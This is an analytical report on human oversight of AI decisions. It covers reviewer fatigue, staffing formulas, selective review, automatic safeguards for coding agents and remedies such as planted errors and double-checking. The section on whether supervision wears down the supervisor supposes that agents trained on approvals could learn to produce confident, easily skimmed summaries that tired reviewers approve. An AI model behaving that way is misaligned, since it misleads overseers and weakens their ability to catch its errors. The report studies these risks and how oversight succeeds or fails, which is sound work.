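Even the link between brain fry and wanting to leave a job could have other explanations. An understaffed team might use more AI and have more people who want to leave. People who already dislike their jobs may be quicker to blame the software for their tiredness, and the survey question asked them to judge both whether they felt fatigued and why. One of the researchers told Axios that brain fry was affecting people whom others saw as high performers, who may want to leave because they have better job offers.

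The gap between 34% and 25% in intent to leave is also based on few people. Even if all 1,488 workers used AI, only about 208 had experienced brain fry. Of those 208, about 71 would intend to leave at the 34% rate and 52 at the 25% rate, a difference of 19 people.

BCG's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* says AI tools "may be causing" the exhaustion. Another BCG notice says brain fry can increase errors and the intention to quit, which is a stronger claim than a survey like this can support. The researchers recommend redesigning jobs and limiting how many agents each person oversees, and BCG sells advice on introducing AI. They may well be right, but a company could test the limit on agents by giving some randomly chosen teams fewer agents and recording who resigns over the next year.

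Brain fry is also different from burnout, which is chronic. Respondents reported whether they had ever felt it, so a single episode counts. A finance director quoted in the study couldn't tell whether her work made sense and had to return to it the next day. If a night's sleep is enough to recover, a person could have brain fry now and then and still do the job for years. The researchers also found that AI can reduce emotional exhaustion when it takes over repetitive tasks, so an agent might make some jobs easier to stay in.

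### Whether supervision wears down the supervisor

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that the usual design of agents makes this worse. Their argument has three main parts:

1. **Attention:** An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than a person can follow them, so she begins to approve them without proper checks.
2. **Skill:** Because the agent does the task, she gets less practice at it and becomes worse at recognising mistakes. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar "irony of automation", in which operators lose the skills they need for the rare occasions when they must take over.
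3. **Training:** Developers may treat her approvals as evidence that the agent did well and use them to train it. The agent could then learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve, which would further weaken her attention.

Some of the evidence comes directly from people who supervise agents, but Mitchell and colleagues borrow much of it from other settings:

| Part of the argument | Direct evidence | Borrowed evidence |
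|---|---|---|
| Attention | Research on programmers' shortcuts; programmers' own accounts of tedious review | Older research on automation bias and complacency |
| Skill | Signs that programmers feel distant from code they review | Bainbridge's work; studies of skill loss; brain recordings of people writing essays with AI |
| Training | None that shows the full loop | Studies in which people preferred AI models that flattered them |

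The strongest direct evidence is about attention. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed automated tests. These shortcuts save time and are often sensible, but a programmer who relies on them will miss any mistake that the tests don't cover. Anthropic's experiment measured how many dangerous commands people miss.

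The claim about skill is plausible but much less certain. Someone who writes an essay with a chatbot isn't supervising an agent, and lower brain connectivity during that task doesn't show that she would later be worse at finding mistakes. A more direct test would give the same faulty code to two groups of programmers who were equally good a year earlier, one that had since mostly supervised agents and one that had kept writing code.

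The third part is a warning about what could happen. Training on approvals is a reasonable worry if people approve almost everything, but a developer could reduce the risk by independently checking a sample of the approved work.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because evaluating a search result is much easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out, and because agents are changing faster than researchers can study their effects. Programmers do seem to be adapting, but partly by setting the software to proceed without their approval.

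Skill could also become scarce because companies hire fewer beginners. At Anthropic, junior staff fell from 21% of technical employees in early 2025 to 14%, and from 27% of technical hires to 9%, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Hiring managers there increasingly look for judgment and the ability to work independently. Hochstein worries that if the whole industry stops hiring junior engineers, it will eventually run out of senior ones. Anthropic can recruit experienced people from other companies only as long as somebody trains them.

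### The case for dropping routine approval

Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, thinks companies shouldn't rely on people to approve agents' actions one after another. He told The Register that these reviewers start by doing a good job, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Hembree (2026) reports in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Brandwine compares them to hospital staff with alert fatigue.

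Brandwine's alternative combines narrow permissions, automatic safeguards and complete records of what each agent does. Every agent has its own identity in the records, and the person it works for is responsible for its actions. Hembree notes that Amazon sells services for running agents, and that customers can run far more agents if nobody has to approve each step.

In August 2026, Anthropic began to make "auto mode" the default for many Claude Code users. In this mode, another program checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment. Of the 116 it missed, the human testers refused only six. Adding a person to approve every command would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

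This is good evidence against routine approval, though it comes from a company that benefits when its agents run without interruption. The comparison also leaves out how often each reviewer blocked harmless commands, which matters because a program could catch every dangerous command by blocking everything. Software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant approval doesn't keep people safe, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims (Willison, 2026). He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause serious harm.

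Brandwine agrees with the usual reply to his argument, that a person must still answer for consequential decisions. If his agent writes a script that causes an outage, he says, "that's still my responsibility". IBM has also called for human accountability at every stage of AI development, but it warns that simply putting a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering", which sounds much like Elish's moral crumple zone. The remaining disagreement is about whether the responsible person must review an action before the agent takes it.

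Holding someone responsible afterwards may be enough for an outage that engineers can quickly repair, but a wrongly refused loan applicant also needs somebody to reverse the refusal. It is also fairer to hold an engineer responsible if he chose the agent's permissions than to blame an employee whose company gave her five agents and a tight deadline. However, detailed records of what the agents assigned to her did could make it easier to blame her.

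The two sides are fairly close in practice. Mitchell and colleagues also want to save people's attention for decisions that need human judgment, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Petra's bank could let the agent collect documents within strict limits and leave her to decide each refusal. She would then have fewer interruptions and more time to read, unless the bank raised her quota above 200 files in response.

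## How many reviewers a duty needs: a worked calculation

Petra has two minutes per file because of how many reviewers her bank employs. With twice as many, she would have four. The AI Act sets no number, but anyone who knows the caseload can work one out:

reviewers needed = (cases per year × minutes per case) ÷ (review minutes per person per year)

In this example, a public agency's software decides 1,000,000 benefit claims a year. A person reviews every decision before it takes effect, spending an average of five minutes on each. Each reviewer has 1,200 hours a year for this, or just over five and a half hours a day for about 215 working days. Breaks, meetings and training take up the rest of the day.

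The reviews take 5,000,000 minutes a year and each reviewer has 72,000 available, so the agency needs about 69 reviewers. At Petra's two minutes per review, it would need 28. At 1.2 seconds, the average reported for Cigna's doctors (which Cigna disputes), it would need 0.3, so one person could finish the year's reviews in under four months. The other numbers affect the result much less. If each reviewer spent 1,400 hours a year on reviews instead of 1,200, the agency would still need 60.

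### Turnover and growth

If 40% of the 69 reviewers leave each year, the agency has to replace about 28 people. If each replacement trains for three months before reviewing anything, the agency loses about seven person-years of work each year. To keep 69 people reviewing, it has to employ 69.4 ÷ (1 − 0.4 × 0.25), or about 77. This assumes that it fills every vacancy at once. If each job stays empty for two months first, it needs 83 posts.

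Better conditions can therefore offset part of their cost by reducing turnover. Turnover among San Francisco's airport screeners fell from 94.7% to 18.7% after their pay and benefits improved. If training takes three months, the same fall would reduce the staff this agency needs from 91 to 73. The savings would cover a raise of about 25% for the remaining staff, less than half the 55% by which the screeners' average pay rose.

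Hiring also has to keep up with the caseload. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) proves that a workload growing by a fixed percentage each year will eventually overtake a staff that grows by a fixed number of people each year. If claims grew by 30% a year, doubling the team to 139 would be enough for only 2.6 years. The paper is mainly about patent offices, courts and academic journals, where people can use AI to submit far more than before. In December 2025, Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month. A benefits agency's caseload depends more on how many people are ill or out of work, so steady growth of 30% seems unlikely there.

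An agency that can't hire quickly enough could slow the software down instead. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer, then adding reviewers, introducing delays or pausing low-priority AI agents when the load exceeds that limit. In a benefits agency, delays would make people wait longer for their money.

### Whether full review does more good than harm

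Suppose 2% of the software's decisions, or 20,000 a year, are wrong. Reviewers correct half of these errors but wrongly change 2% of the correct decisions.

The agency pays 69 reviewers, who correct 10,000 wrong decisions but make 19,600 correct ones wrong. It ends up with 29,600 wrong decisions instead of 20,000. By this count, the agency would do better to have a few people approve everything unread, which would leave the total at 20,000.

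These reviewers aren't especially careless. They are 25 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a correct one, but there are 49 correct decisions for every wrong one. If *B* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *D* the share of wrong ones that reviewers correct and *F* the share of correct ones that they spoil, review reduces the number of mistakes only if:

*D* ÷ *F* > (1 − *B*) ÷ *B*

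When 2% of decisions are wrong, the right-hand side is 49. Even reviewers who caught every error would fix only 400 more decisions than they spoiled if they wrongly changed 2% of the correct ones.

Real reviewers may do worse than this. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who could overrule an algorithm's bail recommendations. When overruling it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than they would have by overruling it at random. At an error rate of 2%, random changes would make 49 correct decisions wrong for each wrong one they corrected. Bail predictions are presumably wrong far more often than that, so the ratio there would be lower. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked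 and less likely to overreact to striking events. The value of review therefore depends heavily on who does it, which the staffing formula does not include.

The count also weights all mistakes equally. Many people would accept two undeserved payments to spare one person a wrongful refusal. The reviewers in the example make 1.96 new mistakes for each one they repair, so if most of the software's errors are wrongful refusals and most of the reviewers' errors are undeserved payments, full review just about breaks even at that rate, not counting salaries.

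A manager couldn't tell this from the override rate, which is only about 3% even though two in three of the changes are mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, recommends measuring how often reviewers accept the machine's errors and how often they change correct outputs. An agency that knew both rates could do this calculation with its own figures.

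### Reviewing only the riskiest tenth

Now suppose that the agency can pick out the 100,000 decisions most likely to be wrong, and that this tenth of all decisions contains 60% of the errors. Reviewers still take five minutes per case, catch half the errors in the cases they review, and wrongly change 2% of the correct decisions.

| | Review everything | Review the riskiest tenth |
|---|---:|---:|
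| Reviewers needed, before turnover | 69 | 7 |
| Wrong decisions among those reviewed | 20,000 | 12,000 |
| Decisions repaired | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Decisions spoiled | 19,600 | 1,760 |
| Net change in correct decisions | −9,600 | +4,240 |
| Wrong decisions left | 29,600 | 15,760 |

Selective review does better because 12% of the decisions in the chosen tenth are wrong. At that error rate, reviewers correct more decisions than they make wrong if they are more than about seven times as likely to change a wrong decision as a correct one, and these reviewers are 25 times as likely. Reviewing the other 900,000 cases would take 62 more people, who would correct 4,000 wrong decisions but make 17,840 correct ones wrong.

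All of these numbers are invented, so the next table shows how much the results depend on them. It halves and doubles one assumption at a time and gives the net change in correct decisions.

| Assumption | Everything, if halved | Everything, if doubled | Tenth, if halved | Tenth, if doubled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% of decisions are wrong | −14,800 | +800 | +1,120 | +10,480 |
| Reviewers catch 50% of errors | −14,600 | +400 | +1,240 | +10,240 |
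| Reviewers spoil 2% of correct decisions | +200 | −29,200 | +5,120 | +2,480 |
| The riskiest tenth holds 60% of errors | −9,600 | – | +1,120 | – |

The result for full review depends most on how often reviewers change correct decisions to wrong ones. Doubling that rate worsens the result by 19,600 decisions, almost twice the effect of any other change in the table. The result for selective review depends most on the software's error rate and the share of errors caught.

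The second table leaves out minutes per case because the calculation assumes they affect only the number of staff, but in practice they also affect quality. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them with fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. If the benefits agency cut its reviews from five minutes to two, it would need about 40 fewer people but would probably catch fewer errors. It is hard to say whether it would also wrongly change fewer correct decisions, since hurried reviewers may change fewer decisions overall.

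### Whether software can find the riskiest cases

The assumption that a tenth of cases contains 60% of the errors could be too cautious or far too generous. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), a program ranked hiring decisions by how biased they seemed. The top 5% contained 55% of the candidates whom bias had harmed, compared with 6% in a random selection. But that program checked for only one kind of error, whereas a benefits agency would have to find every kind.

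Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, got a much weaker result from the more common method of sending a case to a person when the AI's confidence score is low. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sorted 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 topics, and Yorke compared its answers with those of human coders. In the default set-up, 36% of answers scored below the cut-off of 0.99. Answers above the cut-off were right 83.6% of the time, compared with 69.6% for all answers. The 36% below it therefore contained only about two-thirds of the errors.

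If the agency's errors were spread out like that, it would need 25 reviewers for 360,000 cases. They would correct about 6,500 wrong decisions and overturn about 6,900 right ones, so even selective review would do slightly more harm than good.

The same cut-off also produced very different workloads when Yorke changed the instructions to the model. Across eight set-ups with nearly equal accuracy, the share of answers flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. The agency would need less than one reviewer at the lowest rate and 28 at the highest. The lowest figure came from a set-up in which the model reasoned before answering, and the method may have taken the score from the wrong point in the text. An agency could easily make the same mistake, and its managers might take the shorter queue as good news.

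Selective review also becomes less useful as AI improves. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) ran an experiment in which people without special training judged whether statements were true. The best arrangement let the AI decide when it was confident and gave people the uncertain cases. In the August 2026 version, they estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, giving people some cases would still be best, but only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. Professional reviewers might add more, especially if they could phone a claimant or look at documents the AI never had.

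### What selective review costs

In the example, 8,000 of the 900,000 decisions that nobody reviews are wrong. Like the suspicious payments below U.S. Bank's cut-off, these errors don't appear in any measure of the reviewers' performance. The agency could check a random 1,000 of the unreviewed decisions in about 83 hours, but it would need to check them more carefully than usual. The sample would contain about nine errors. The ordinary reviewers would find four or five of them and also object to about 20 correct decisions, so they would greatly overstate the number of mistakes.

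The seven reviewers would see only difficult cases. With errors in 12% of their files instead of 2%, the low-prevalence effect should be weaker and the work more rewarding. But a reviewer who never sees an ordinary claim may forget what one looks like, and she gets no easy files between the hard ones. Hard cases probably also take longer than average. If each took 15 minutes, the agency would need 21 reviewers instead of seven. Reviewers are also more likely to wrongly change a correct decision when it looks doubtful, and if they did this to more than 6.8% of such decisions, the gain would disappear.

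A small team is also more fragile. If one of seven reviewers leaves, each of the others has 17% more work until a replacement finishes training. In a team of 69, the same departure adds about 1.5%.

The law may not allow selective review. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the 900,000 unreviewed decisions would be solely automated. For those that significantly affected people, the agency would need an exception, such as a national law that authorises them. California requires a clinician to make every decision to deny care as medically unnecessary, whatever the software's confidence score.

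Other laws let the software decide but give people a right to human review on request. Selective review can't replace that right. Suppose the agency refuses 300,000 claims a year, 3% of those people ask for a review, and each review takes half an hour. That adds 4,500 hours, or nearly four reviewers, to the original seven, for a total of about 11, which is still far below 69.

### Official estimates

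The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) puts the cost of human oversight at €7,764 for an average AI system. This consists of:

- €6,400 a year for a tenth of a data scientist's time;
- €500 for software;
- €864 for 27 hours of administrative work, including staff training, at €32 an hour.

By the agency's measure, a tenth of a person is 120 review hours a year. Spread over 1,000,000 decisions, that is 0.43 seconds each, about a third of the time reported at Cigna. At five minutes per decision, 120 hours would cover 1,440 decisions. At the study's wage of €32 an hour, reviewing every decision for five minutes would cost about €2.7 million a year, and reviewing a tenth of them would cost about €270,000.

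The estimate is less careless than this comparison makes it look, because it is an average for many kinds of system. A tenth of a data scientist may be enough to watch for malfunctions in a system that doesn't need a person to check each output. The study also warns that the duty is "not easily applied to standardised tables", because oversight can mean anything from approving every output in advance to providing a stop button, and it lists what would count as meaningful oversight among its unknowns. But the estimate is a cost per system, not per case, so it is the same for a program that makes 1,000 decisions a year as for one that makes 1,000,000, and a bank can't use it to plan a job like Petra's.

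Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026), the state's official estimate, includes no reviewers. It budgets for 0.4 of a full-time government lawyer, for one year, to help write the rules. Such notes cover the state's own costs, not those of private employers, but the law also applies to public benefits and essential government services. The note assumes that state agencies can begin complying within their existing budgets. Any agency that needs more can ask for it in a later budget. The four extra reviewers in the example above would be about nine times the staff the note budgets for, and the agency would need them every year.

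## What has been tried to keep review work effective and bearable

Hiring more reviewers doesn't by itself make them catch a larger share of errors or wrongly change fewer correct decisions. Other remedies are meant to improve accuracy, reduce strain or persuade reviewers to stay, but a remedy that does one of these may not do the others. For example, more breaks may make reviewers feel much better without helping them catch more mistakes.

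### Breaks, rotation and shorter hours

Rest and a change of task should restore a reviewer's attention, and rest does seem to reduce tiredness. In the laboratory experiment *Cross-Modal Conflict Increases With Time-on-Task in a Temporal Discrimination Task*, 23 people reported much more fatigue after a long stretch of a demanding task, and less after a break.

The effect on errors is less encouraging. *Face matching in a long task* tested how accurately people judged whether two faces belonged to the same person, as a border officer does with a passport. Their accuracy fell over time even when they had to take breaks or switch desks. Switching desks is a much smaller change than switching tasks, so Petra might still make fewer errors if she spent her afternoons on the phone to applicants.

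*Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review of research on shifts, finds contradictory evidence about how long people can work without a break, possibly because the jobs studied differ so much. It also cites research that found fatigue and incident risk follow different trends as working hours change. The least tiring roster may therefore not prevent the most errors.

Uber's four-hour limit for safety drivers can't settle the question, because the company made other changes after the same crash.

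### Planted errors

Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns or bombs into the X-rays of real bags and tells the screener straight away whether she spotted them. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this shows screeners threats more often, gives them feedback the job otherwise lacks, and lets managers measure their performance.

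Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the ordinary pictures. When the researchers added 50 pictures with feedback to a set of 250, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary pictures, and false alarms stayed very rare. Showing the extra pictures in one block or scattering them through the task made little difference.

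In further experiments, students had to look for either a T or an O, and planted pictures helped mainly with whichever letter the researchers had planted more often. Eye tracking suggested that students looked more readily at shapes resembling that letter but didn't search more of the picture. The benefit also seemed to come from making targets feel more common, not from the feedback alone. If Petra's bank planted files with outdated addresses, she would probably find more outdated addresses but still miss a payslip that contradicts the score.

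A bank could take suitable files from its records of borrowers who repaid, disguise 50 of them as new refusals each week, and mix them in with Petra's 1,000. If she overturned 30 of them, her detection rate would be about 60%, give or take 14 percentage points, and after four weeks the margin would shrink to about seven. The extra files would take her 100 minutes a week. The estimate might be too high, since a borrower the bank once approved is probably easier to recognise than a borderline case, but it would be far more informative than her override rate.

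Planted files could either ease or add to reviewers' strain. Feedback is important for motivation, but American airport screeners who fall below a monthly standard must take remedial training, and reviewers might see the planted files as a trap. Becker and colleagues measured neither strain nor retention, and they say only that working screeners might benefit directly.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

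Reviewers who have already reached their own conclusion should be less inclined to adopt the AI's. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, says that revealing the AI's answer later can reduce automation bias. Green also expected this to help.

It didn't help in an experiment reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 13 November 2026). In the experiment, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI's classification of each. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, then made it steadily worse. It was right 90% of the time in the first ten recordings, then 60%,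 then 50% and finally 0%.

Half of the physicians saw the AI's opinion first. The others gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could change their minds. Across both groups, the share of correct final answers fell from 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten. The physicians who answered first did no better overall, and in the last ten recordings they did worse, with 52% correct compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's opinion first.

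The physicians who judged first gave initial answers that were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. They evidently could still hear the difference, but some abandoned correct answers because of the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

Their confidence in their initial answers also fell, although their accuracy didn't. The drop in confidence came before the drop in their trust in the AI. This is worrying for strain too, because a sense of ineffectiveness is part of burnout. But the experiment measured confidence in a single session, not burnout over months. It also had only 24 people in each group and gave them no patient to examine. In the last ten recordings, it paired each sound with an image from a different recording, and a milder malfunction might produce a different result.

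Reviewers' first answers could still be valuable if someone else looks at them. Suppose a doctor classifies 80% of heart sounds correctly without help, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. When the AI is right 90% of the time, the two disagree on 26% of recordings. When it is always wrong, they disagree on 80%. A hospital that counted these disagreements would notice the malfunction even if no individual doctor did. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call monitoring an AI's performance across many cases "systemic oversight" and treat it as a separate job from correcting single outputs. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to detect changes in an AI's performance.

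### Warnings and training

Article 14 of the AI Act relies on reviewers being aware of automation bias. An experiment by the European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, gives some idea of how much effect a warning about this bias can have. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

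Some professionals worked without AI. Others got advice from either a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these professionals followed its advice as much as the other group followed the fair model's.

Without AI, the professionals had favoured women. The fair model removed that preference but didn't reduce bias by nationality. The generic model turned the preference into discrimination against women and also led to discrimination against Italians. EU Policy Lab (2025), in the Commission's summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

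Participants often disagreed with the AI but still absorbed some of its bias. They chose the applicant with the better AI grade only about 55% of the time, even when the two grades were far apart, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. The experiment did not test the generic model without a warning, so the warning may have had some effect, but it clearly did not eliminate the discrimination.

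Familiarity with technology may not protect reviewers either. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of schoolwork marked 5 out of 10. The work always deserved either 8 or 2, which teachers could easily work out from a list showing which answers were correct. Some teachers read that the mark came from a colleague, others that it came from an AI.

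When a mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague. After adjusting for other differences, their own marks were about 1.7 points from the right one when they thought an AI had given the original, compared with 1.4 when they thought a colleague had, which is an error 22% larger. When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference. The extra deference to harsh AI marks appeared among younger teachers, those with higher degrees and those confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain. Petra sees only harsh judgments from her program, because every file she gets is a refusal.

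Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers' belief in the AI's ability. That explanation is shaky because teachers rated ability after marking the work, and on average they rated the AI below the colleague.

Training that shows people actual failures could do more than a warning. EDPS cites research in which such training reduced automation bias, and recommends that trainees see cases the system got wrong and practise responding to them. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs with racially biased AI. Bias fell by 13% when people first took an implicit association test, which is designed to reveal unconscious prejudice, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The test came just before the task, and its effect may well wear off when somebody reviews applications every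 day.

Experience seems to make reviewers less likely to be misled by wrong suggestions, but it is far from complete protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced readers from 82% to 46%. If experience explains the difference, keeping reviewers in the job should also help them catch errors. But people who stay in radiology for many years may differ from beginners in other ways.

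### A second reviewer

The EDPS distinguishes two forms of double-checking. In a sequential check, the second reviewer sees the first reviewer's decision and confirms or challenges it. In a parallel check, both reviewers decide without knowing what the other thinks.

A second reviewer who sees "confirmed" on a file has a reason to be less careful, because a colleague has supposedly read it already. So does the first reviewer, who knows somebody will check after her. Even if both are conscientious, the first answer can influence the second. In the Greek experiment, teachers who thought they were correcting a colleague's harsh mark, which was three points off, still ended up about 1.4 points from the right one. No group marked the work without seeing a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much of that gap came from the first mark.

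Let *m* be the share of mistakes that each reviewer misses. If their misses are independent, both miss a given mistake with probability *m*². If the misses have a correlation of *r*, the probability is:

*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

Suppose 20 of Petra's 1,000 refusals are mistakes and each reviewer misses 40% of them.

| Arrangement | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---:|
| One reviewer | 8.0 |
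| Two reviewers, independent misses | 3.2 |
| Two reviewers, correlation of 0.5 | 5.6 |
| Second reviewer sees the first answer and properly reads one confirmed file in ten | 7.5 |

In the last arrangement, the bank pays for a second person and catches about one more mistake every two weeks. A parallel check is much better, but the two reviewers' misses will seldom be fully independent. Both reviewers see the same score and documents and have had the same training, and a file that is hard for one is probably hard for the other. The bank could make their misses less correlated by giving them different information, for instance by hiding the score from one.

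The bank also has to decide what happens when the two reviewers disagree. If either can overturn a refusal, and each wrongly overturns 2% of the 980 sound ones, together they wrongly overturn about 39, compared with about 20 for one reviewer. If both must agree, they wrongly overturn almost none but catch only about seven of the 20 mistaken refusals, fewer than one reviewer would alone. A third person could settle disagreements, at extra cost. The AI Act's rule on biometric matches avoids this problem because both checkers must confirm a match, so either can stop a false one.

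Laboratory evidence on double-checking is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which it reduced the low-prevalence effect and an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which it didn't. They add that it may be too expensive. A bank that introduced it without hiring more staff would have to cut each reading from two minutes to one. None of this research measured whether working in pairs makes the job easier to bear, though the Uber drivers' accounts suggest that having company helped them concentrate.

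### Richer jobs and real authority

Work-design theory concerns how a job's content and organisation affect the people who do it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) applied a version called SMART, which holds that good work is stimulating, gives people mastery and autonomy, connects them with others, and makes tolerable demands.

Four workshops each had three participants with experience of marking students' work in computer science or psychology. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most started to re-mark everything but found this impossible and frustrating. Some felt useless, bored or tired. One participant concentrated on students whom the AI might have failed by mistake, and had a better experience than the rest of the group. Another looked for undeserved full marks and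 felt bad about lowering students' grades.

The groups then designed screens on paper that sorted answers by the AI's confidence or by how close a student was to failing, showed progress bars, and let reviewers share odd answers with colleagues. Two groups left out the button for accepting each mark, because with it they felt tempted to re-mark every answer. Faas and colleagues turned these ideas into 12 points for designers to consider, such as giving reviewers varied cases, a clear role and feedback on what their corrections achieved.

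The workshops are a good source of ideas about what makes checking unpleasant, and they revealed that experts slip back into their old job, a problem a questionnaire might have missed. They can't show whether the proposed screens work, because nobody built the screens or counted the errors people caught with them. And 20 minutes is little evidence of what the job is like in a reviewer's third year. Some suggestions could reduce accuracy. One group wanted a dancing penguin to represent the AI, but Faas and colleagues warn that a friendly, human-like AI may make people trust it too much. Removing the accept button amounts to selective review, which some laws don't allow.

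Authority probably matters for both outcomes, but it isn't enough. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could override the AI whenever they liked. In interviews and workshops afterwards, 13 of them discussed how they decide at work, and they generally put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override and more feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Even if a bank gave Petra full authority and protected her from dismissal for using it, she might still confirm doubtful refusals if she believed the bank wanted her to.

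### What EDPS recommends and what has evidence

The EDPS paper covers most of these remedies and several others. A dash in the table means that neither the paper nor the other research described above reports a test of that remedy.

| Measure | Errors caught | Strain or retention |
|---|---|---|
| Stable contracts, fair pay, healthy hours | Weak evidence from US airports | Turnover fell by four-fifths among San Francisco screeners |
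| Enough time for each review | Forced delays didn't help in visual search; patent examiners with less time searched less | – |
| Training with examples of failures | Less automation bias in research EDPS cites | – |
| Explanations of the AI's decisions | Mixed | – |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | No gain among 48 physicians | Confidence fell as the AI got worse |
| Second reviewer | Mixed laboratory results | – |
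| Planted test items | Laboratory gain, mainly for the kind planted | – |
| Term limits or rotation for overseers | – | – |
| Audits of how reviewers work | – | – |
| Feedback from the people affected | – | – |

Explanations show how hard it is to put such a list into practice. The EDPS cites a study in which explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation simple. But in another study, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited, easily understood explanation, perhaps because they more readily believed an explanation that was easy to follow.

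Johann Laux proposes term limits as one way for organisations to build distrust of their own overseers into the system. Somebody who leaves after two years has less time to become loyal to the software's supplier. Term limits make sense for auditors and review panels, but an employer that applied them to people like Petra would regularly lose the experienced reviewers who seem best at resisting wrong suggestions.

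Better pay and conditions are the only measure that has been studied for months among working reviewers, with other jobs for comparison. They clearly reduced turnover, but did not clearly increase the number of errors caught. TaskUs followed its moderators' wellness programme for about 14 months, but had no control group and did not measure the moderators' accuracy. Airports have used planted images on working screeners for years, which shows that the method is practical, but not how much it improves detection.

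Planted files would make it easier to test the other remedies. Suppose Petra's bank halved the quota for five of its ten reviewers for six months and gave each of the ten 50 planted files a week. It would have about 13,000 results, enough to show a fairly small difference in the share of mistakes caught. It would learn almost nothing about retention, because at an annual turnover of 30% only one or two of the ten would leave, and chance could easily explain which group they came from. To find out whether a lower quota keeps people in the job, many employers would have to run the same trial together, and for longer.
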